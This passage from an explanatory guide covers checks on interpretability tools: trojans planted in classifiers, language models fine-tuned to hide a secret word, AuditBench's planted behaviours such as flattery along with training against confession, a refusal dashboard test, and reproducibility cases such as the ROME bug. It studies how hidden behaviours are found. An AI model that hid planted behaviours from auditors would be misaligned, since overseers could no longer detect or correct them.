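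The same method works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The model predicted the label correctly over 97 percent of the time, yet only 8.6 percent of its attention went to the articles, which made up 7.9 percent of the words.

In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, and those in the first half were decoys. Over 11 training runs, the useful articles received 12.0 percent of the attention on average, and the published figures imply about 12.6 percent for the decoys. The model may have obtained the clue from neighbouring words, whose vectors also contained information about the articles. But using attention to rank words by importance would have placed the decoys as high as the real clue.

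*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a trigger that makes a model give a particular wrong answer. For example, a smiley-face patch made the classifier label an image as a bullfrog. Even when given images that contained the trigger, most of the 16 attribution tools tested struggled to locate it better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

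Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that generate pictures of possible triggers. They asked 1,000 people to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5 percent. The best single method scored 47 percent, and all nine together scored 49 percent. The combined result varied widely with the type of trigger:

| Type of trigger | How often it fooled the classifier | People who identified it |
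|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image | 92–98% | 58% |
| Style of the whole image | 82–100% | 7.5% |
| Ordinary object, such as a fork | 31–43% | 81% |

The triggers with the weakest effect on the model were the easiest to identify, so a strong effect doesn't make a planted trigger easy to find. The survey's format may have contributed to this result, because the answer options were words for ordinary objects and pictures for the other triggers.

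### Models that keep a secret

In newer tests, researchers plant information in a language model's weights. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer a wide range of questions about activations. They tested the verbalizers on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned, each to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was in neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning data. The verbalizers named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

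The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, so it couldn't have learned the secrets itself, and reconstructing the prompt wouldn't have revealed them. This test is therefore better evidence than most tests of verbalizers. In another test, the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the oracle scored 59 percent against 52 percent, but it might have done this by reconstructing the prompt and decoding the instruction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such shortcuts make oracles hard to evaluate.

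Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the test with invented people. For the open models, accuracy was about 5 percent without oracle training and about 14 percent with it. It's hard to know how much of the shortfall is due to the oracle, because the planted knowledge may not have been robust enough for any tool to read. The fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same facts were posed as yes-or-no questions.

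Every Gemma model in the secret-word test had a secret word, so the test gives a hit rate, 21 percent, but no false-alarm rate. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, warns that an oracle may "confabulate plausible guesses". If an engineer asks an oracle for the secret word of a model that has none, the oracle will probably still give one.

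In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used a second language model to question each version and generate ten guesses about what had been planted, and counted a run as a success if at least one guess was correct. The success rate was 35.5 percent with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with a tool that generated many openings for the tested version to complete.

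This scoring doesn't penalize false alarms, even if the investigator makes nine wrong guesses. But false leads still lowered the investigator's success rate, which fell to 22.3 percent when it could steer the target towards honesty. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time pursuing it.

Researchers also need to check that the planted behaviour is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of an ordinary Qwen3-14B also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 models passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may be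 right.

### Planting a signal in the dashboard

The engineer can test the refusal dashboard without training anything. The engineer picks a random direction u of length 1 at layer 14, adds the name "teapot" to the label table, and sets up a readout that shows this name when h·u is high. The engineer also adds a second name, "anchor", with a different random direction v that nobody will add to an activation.

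A colleague then runs 200 prompts. For a random half of them, a hook adds 10u to the activation before the logging code copies it. The engineer counts the reports of each name without knowing which half is which. These results are invented:

| Name | Reports in 100 runs with the plant | Reports in 100 runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| "teapot" | 92 | 4 |
| "anchor" | 31 | 3 |

The dashboard found the planted signal in 92 percent of the runs that had it and raised a false alarm in 4 percent of the runs that didn't. Every report of "anchor" is a false alarm. If the only problem were a low detection threshold, "anchor" would appear about equally often in both columns, but it appears mostly when the teapot signal is present.

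The directions are probably not the cause. In 4,096 dimensions, u·v is typically about 0.016, so adding 10u changes the anchor score by only about 0.16. The engineer should check the steps after the readout. For example, a language model that summarizes the scores may have both names in its prompt and mention them together.

Even with a hit rate of 92 percent, many of the dashboard's reports can be wrong if the signal is rare. Suppose the same rates apply to a real signal that occurs in 50 of 1,000 prompts. The dashboard will report it in 46 of those 50, and also in 38 of the other 950. Only 46 of the 84 reports, or 55 percent, will be correct.

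This experiment tests the code between the hook and the screen, but not whether "refusal" is the right name for the dashboard's existing score. To test the name, the engineer could fine-tune a copy of the model to refuse any request that mentions a teapot, and confirm that it does. If the score measures refusal, it should be high for teapot requests in the copy and low for the same requests in the original. A score that measures danger instead would probably stay low in both.

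### Do the results carry over to natural signals?

The main objection to planted signals is that they may be simpler or stronger than natural ones. Strength is the easier problem. The engineer can measure how far real refusals move activations along the refusal direction, then repeat the teapot experiment at that strength. If real refusals move activations by about 2, a hit rate measured with 10u is of little use.

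Differences in kind are harder to deal with, and AuditBench is a reason to worry about them. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour either with documents that described it or with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a method that also penalized confessions. The table shows how five tools that read or change activations affected the investigator's success rate, on average.

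| Planted with | Training against confession | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive examples | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Evasive examples | Almost none |
| Documents | Confessions penalized too | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions penalized too | Fell by 3.8 points |

A researcher who had tested only the models in the top row would have recommended these tools. If success doesn't carry over from one way of planting a behaviour to another, there is little reason to assume it carries over to behaviours nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether it does. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which would make planted behaviours easier to find. The fine-tuning data for Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word models was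 90 percent ordinary chat to reduce this effect.

Some evidence points the other way. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC had rejected, the accuracy of their networks changed much as it did in ordinarily trained ones. Tracr's networks resembled the ordinarily trained ones less closely in this respect. But all of these networks were tiny, and each performed a single task.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on their networks will also fail on large language models. That is plausible, but a tool that fails because of the small gradients in their networks might do better on others. Casper and colleagues are more cautious. They expect real bugs to be harder to find than trojans, but consider it unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool.

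If the dashboard misses the teapot refusals in the fine-tuned copy, the engineer has good reason to distrust a reading of "refusal: 0.05". Even if the dashboard catches them, it may miss refusals the model learned in ordinary safety training.

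## Reproducing the result with other code, seeds and inputs

One engineer can run all the checks described so far with one copy of the code. A fault in that code that nobody thought to test for may affect the checks as well as the original reading. Repeating the work can expose the fault, but only if the repetition doesn't use the faulty part.

Rerunning the same code on the same inputs is the weakest kind of repetition. If output[0] selects only the first prompt by mistake, it will do so on every run, and the matching numbers will look like confirmation. A stronger check is for a second programmer to write new code from a description of what the old code was supposed to do. The second programmer may also make mistakes, but is unlikely to make the same ones.

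| What changes | What the repetition can expose | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Old cache entries, leftover hooks, notebook cells run out of order | Every fault in the code |
| The random seed | A result that depends on a lucky starting point | The code, the data and the model |
| The SAE | Latents that only one dictionary contains | The activations and the method of labelling |
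| The dataset | Names that fit only one collection of texts | The code |
| The library | Wrong hook points, missing steps, altered weights | Errors in the method itself |
| The model | Quirks of one set of weights | Errors in the method itself |

Two libraries may not be fully independent. For example, nnterp and the newer version of TransformerLens both run Hugging Face's implementation of a model, so a fault in that implementation would appear in both. A result that doesn't carry over to a new model may still be correct for the original one, because the two models may work differently.

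A failed reproduction can also be the reproducer's fault. In one public exchange, a reader tried to match the activations that a tutorial had collected from the attention layers of Llama 2. The tutorial's code wrapped the attention module and saved its output during an ordinary run. The reader instead called the module directly on the token embeddings and got different numbers. After the tutorial's author suggested looking at Hugging Face's source code, the reader noticed that each layer normalizes its input before attention. Adding that step made the numbers match. Running the tutorial's own code would have given the right numbers immediately, but the reader wouldn't have learned that they depend on the normalization.

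### Facts that seemed to break the model

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a fact in a language model by editing one weight matrix. Several groups of researchers noticed that a single edit could wreck the model, making it repeat one word endlessly and fail at unrelated tasks. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the problem to the original code, though it had looked as if certain facts were impossible to edit safely.

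ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject of a fact, into a value v, which leads to the answer. To store a new value, the published method adds

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is a fixed matrix calculated from many other keys. The key k is an average over several copies of the prompt, each combined with different random text. The code also used a second key, k₀, from the prompt alone, and computed

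Δ = (v − Wk₀) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

This version still stores the new fact. Multiplying Δ by k₀ cancels the fraction, so (W + Δ)k₀ = v, and the edited model should give the new answer to the original prompt. That may be why the fault was hard to notice. In 99.9 percent of 5,000 separate edits of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the original code made the new fact more probable than the old one.

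The denominator causes the problem. The published denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, is always positive, but the one in the code, kᵀC⁻¹k₀, can be close to zero if the two keys point in different directions. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and k₀ = (0.01, 1), the published denominator is 1 and the one in the code is 0.01, which makes the update about 100 times larger if the numerators are similar.

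Gupta and colleagues isolated the cause by measuring the size of the update for thousands of single edits, which revealed a separate cluster with very large updates. They looked for a reason in the mathematics of the method, found none, and compared the code with the equation. They then wrote two corrected versions, one with the averaged key everywhere and one with the plain key everywhere. After 5,000 consecutive edits, GPT-J's overall editing score was 57.5 with the original code, 80.2 with the averaged key and 75.6 with the plain key. Since both consistent versions helped, the fault was mixing the keys, not choosing the wrong one.

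In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same fault and worked out which facts triggered it. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for normal ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, was 69 before editing. It rose as high as 26,085 after a harmful edit, but stayed below 71 when they used consistent keys.

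In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits concerned a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can't receive information from any other token, and its activations are unlike those of later tokens, so its plain key was far from the averaged one. Llama 2 escaped this problem because its tokenizer adds a start token. When Yang and colleagues removed the start token, Llama 2 collapsed as well. A researcher who had checked the faulty code only on Llama 2 would have seen almost nothing wrong. (It did collapse for 21 of 21,919 facts, all with subjects that end in a period, and the reason is still unknown.)

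Once the corrected code used consistent keys, the edits that used to break GPT-2 XL no longer did, but only 5 percent of them worked, a limitation the fault had hidden. The rate rose to 100 percent when the researchers put random text before the test question, as ROME does when it computes the averaged key.

### An odd pattern that came from training

In other cases the code works correctly, but a strange pattern still needs an explanation. Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. This was surprising because every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a learned matrix. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model, so no single coordinate should be special.

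Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for whatever was treating the coordinates differently. They reproduced the pattern in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured the kurtosis of each activation's coordinates x:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / variance²

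Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and much higher if a few values are enormous. After a random rotation of the activations, it fell to almost exactly 3, as it should when no coordinate is special.

They then tested the suspects one at a time:

| Suspect | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, which has a separate scale for each coordinate | Trained a model with one scale for all coordinates | The outliers remained and were perhaps stronger |
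| Rounding when the model runs | Rotated the trained model's weights | Its predictions barely got worse |
| Rounding during training | Trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers | They learned equally well, and the stream's kurtosis was about 3 |

In one of the rotated models, all the layers computed in one shared set of coordinates, while the stream between them used another. The outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. This suggested that the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights mattered, since Adam, the algorithm that had trained the model, adjusts the weights in those coordinates.

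Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 0.1). Ordinary gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Adam divides each entry by its own recent size, so its first step moves both weights about equally far. Adam would take a different step if the coordinates were rotated. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they reached that conclusion by elimination and couldn't rule out a cause they hadn't thought of.

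Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether Adam was the cause by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero without it. Both runs reached the same loss, though the second took about 16 times as many steps, so worse training doesn't explain the difference. They call the result conclusive, which seems a bit strong for large models, but the experiment changed only the suspected cause and the outcome matched the prediction.

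The outliers are really in the network, so a hook that reports them is working properly. But they can make unrelated activations look similar. If one coordinate is always 20 and the other 1,279 are around 1 in size with random signs, two unrelated activations will have a cosine similarity of about 400/1,679, or 0.24, which a researcher reading a dashboard could mistake for shared meaning.

### An artifact that the model was using

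Researchers can also dismiss a real signal because it looks like a fault. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. In many of these models, maps of the final layer show bright specks on empty sky or plain walls. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) called these specks artifacts in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* and then investigated what they contained.

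In the largest version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37 percent had a norm above 150. The high-norm tokens tended to lie on patches that resembled their neighbours. Probes could recover a token's position in the image 42 percent of the time from ordinary tokens and 23 percent of the time from high-norm ones. But probes that identified the type of aircraft in a picture from a single token were right 17 percent of the time with ordinary tokens and 79 percent of the time with high-norm ones. The model seemed to be reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

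To test this, Darcet and colleagues trained new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that didn't belong to any patch. The high-norm patches disappeared, and the models performed about as well as before or slightly better. A method that finds objects from DINOv2's activations improved from 35 to 55 percent on one dataset.

Later interventions supported the claim that models use these tokens. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found about ten neurons in OpenCLIP, another image model, that were highly active wherever a speck would appear. They could move the specks to any patch, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart, by editing these neurons' activity. Editing the same number of random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave them the same high values. Setting the ten neurons to zero cut the model's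 image classification performance by about 20 percent, so deleting the specks as noise would have damaged the model. Moving the neurons' activity to an extra blank token left performance unchanged.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more models. They defined high-norm tokens as the top 2 percent by norm in each model. The table shows how often a probe identified an image's category from one token.

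| Model | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest size | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The main finding held in the first three models but reversed in PVT-b2, which processes images at several resolutions. Some small models also had high-norm tokens, contrary to the original claim that only large models have them. Bright specks in attention maps didn't always coincide with high norms. The original study couldn't have shown this because it concentrated on a model where they do coincide.

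The small DINOv2 model is a useful accidental null control. Its maps have no specks, but a cutoff at the top 2 percent still selects 2 percent of its tokens, and those were hardly better than the rest.

That cutoff matters for a newer result that seems to contradict the others. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on both kinds of token and removed the five most active latents. This changed the model's representation by 48.17 percent for registers and only 0.31 percent for high-norm patches. But they used small DINOv2 and took the top 2.37 percent of tokens at layer 8, so the "high-norm" patches were probably ordinary ones. The register figure is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active latents changed the representation almost as much (47.05 percent). Most of the change may have come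 from replacing the registers with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. A run that used the reconstruction without removing any latents would measure that effect.

### How much results vary when the code is right

If the engineer trains a second SAE with a new random seed and can't find the "refusal" latent in it, that is less alarming than it sounds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

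SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its similarity to its nearest partner was only 0.10.

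The overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of an older design, found that over 90 percent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also saw more overlap with that design. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

High agreement between SAEs can itself be an artifact if the SAEs weren't independent. Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose think this shared seed probably contributed to the good results of another study, which matched latents between neighbouring layers in the collection. Archetypal SAEs were designed to be more stable, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their stability to a shared starting point.

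A latent can also fail to reappear because the second SAE describes the same part of the activation space with different directions. For example, one SAE might have the latents (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other

(−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3

No two latents have a similarity above 0.67, so none would count as shared, yet each set can reconstruct every vector in the same three-dimensional space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports this pattern in artificial data, where SAEs recovered the right subspace but no single latent lined up with a true feature. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to obey physical equations. Its SAEs had an average similarity of only about 0.35 across seeds, but a measure of how concentrated the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks themselves.

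The engineer can therefore test whether a few latents in the second SAE together separate refused from accepted prompts as well as the original latent did. The number of latents has to be small and fixed in advance. With 16,384 latents in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the whole dictionary can usually reproduce any direction, so a match that used all of them would not show that the result had replicated.

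Circuit searches can also give varying results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined three common tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the entire search on each. To compare two circuits, they counted the edges (connections between components) found in both and divided by the number found in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. Small changes to the wording of the prompts, the type of intervention or the search settings could produce very different circuits. Some of the variation existed before any search, because the exact effect of each edge on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small differed widely from prompt to prompt.

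Such variation may be real, because an edge can have a larger effect on some prompts than on others. The average effect can still be estimated precisely. If it is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. But if the search keeps only edges above 0.2, this edge will be in roughly half of the circuits. Anyone who publishes a refusal circuit should therefore report how many of the 100 repetitions contained each edge, because an edge that appears in 97 of them deserves much more confidence than one that appears in 52.

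### Checking "refusal: 0.91" in order of cost

The engineer can combine these repetitions with the earlier checks. It makes sense to start with those that take the least work, since a fault there would invalidate the later results. The numbers below are invented.

1. Freeze the versions and tokens. The engineer records the exact versions of the model, tokenizer, probe and libraries, along with the number format and hardware, and saves the shed question as a list of token IDs. Three reruns from this list should each give 0.91. If one gives 0.34, something uncontrolled is affecting the score, and there is no stable result to explain yet. The engineer should publish the versions, the token IDs and all three scores.

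2. Reduce the run to one prompt. The engineer restarts the program and runs the shed question alone, without padding or other experiments. If the score falls to 0.12, the original reading depended on another prompt, on padding or on a leftover hook. The inquiry into refusal ends here, and the useful thing to publish is a bug report with the shortest script that produces both numbers.

3. Read the value with a plain hook. A few lines of code that don't use the dashboard's library copy the layer 14 activation and compute w·h + b. If w·h is 2.61 and b is −0.30, the sum is 2.31 and the score is 0.91, as displayed. If the sum is −1.20, the score should be 0.23, so the dashboard's 0.91 is not a reading of layer 14. Trying neighbouring layers and tokens, with and without normalization, will often show what it did read. The engineer should publish the exact hook point and the unrounded values, so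 that other people can find where theirs diverge.

4. Check parity. The engineer compares the log-probabilities from the dashboard's run with those from the plain model. If plain runs differ from each other by up to 0.01 and the dashboard's run differs from them by 0.8, the dashboard is monitoring an altered model. The claim about the original model has to wait until the engineer removes the difference. The noise floor and the largest difference are worth publishing even if the check passes.

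5. Run the nulls. The soup recipe comes first, and if it also scores 0.91, the inquiry is over. Otherwise the engineer trains probes on shuffled labels and on a network with random weights. Suppose the real probe classifies 94 percent of new prompts correctly, the best of 20 shuffled versions 58 percent, and the random network's probe 91 percent. The real probe easily beats chance, but the words of the prompts could explain nearly all of its success. A claim that the model learned to represent refusal should stop here unless harder prompts separate the two networks. The engineer should publish every null score and the number of layers, latents and labels searched.

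6. Test the label on new text. Somebody who hasn't seen any scores writes prompts on which danger and refusal come apart. Some are alarming questions that the model answers, and others are innocent ones that it refuses because its instructions forbid the topic. If the score averages 0.88 on the alarming questions and 0.14 on the refused ones, it follows danger. That ends the claim about refusal, though not the signal, which the engineer can publish under a new name along with the prompts.

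7. Intervene. If the name survives, the engineer removes the signal from prompts that the model refuses and adds a normal amount of it to the recipe request, with random directions of the same size for comparison. If the logits don't change, and an edit known to work does change them, the engineer has no evidence that the model uses the signal at layer 14. It may still predict refusals well, and the engineer can publish it as a predictor. If random directions have the same effect, the result isn't specific to refusal. Either way, the report should include the strengths tested and any damage to other abilities.

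8. Have a second person re-implement the measurement. This person receives the written description, the token IDs and the probe's weights, but not the code, and should get 2.31 to within the noise floor. If the result is different, the two people compare activations layer by layer. The description may have left out a step, like the normalization in the Llama 2 exchange, or one of the programs may have a fault, like ROME's. The older program shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. Once the numbers agree, the second person trains a new probe with another seed and other prompts, and repeats the nulls and the intervention. If this fails, the code is probably right but the finding depends on the original data or seed, and the engineer should publish it with that restriction. If it succeeds, the engineer can publish both programs, the corrected description and the claim that a signal at layer 14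 affects refusals in this model on prompts like these.
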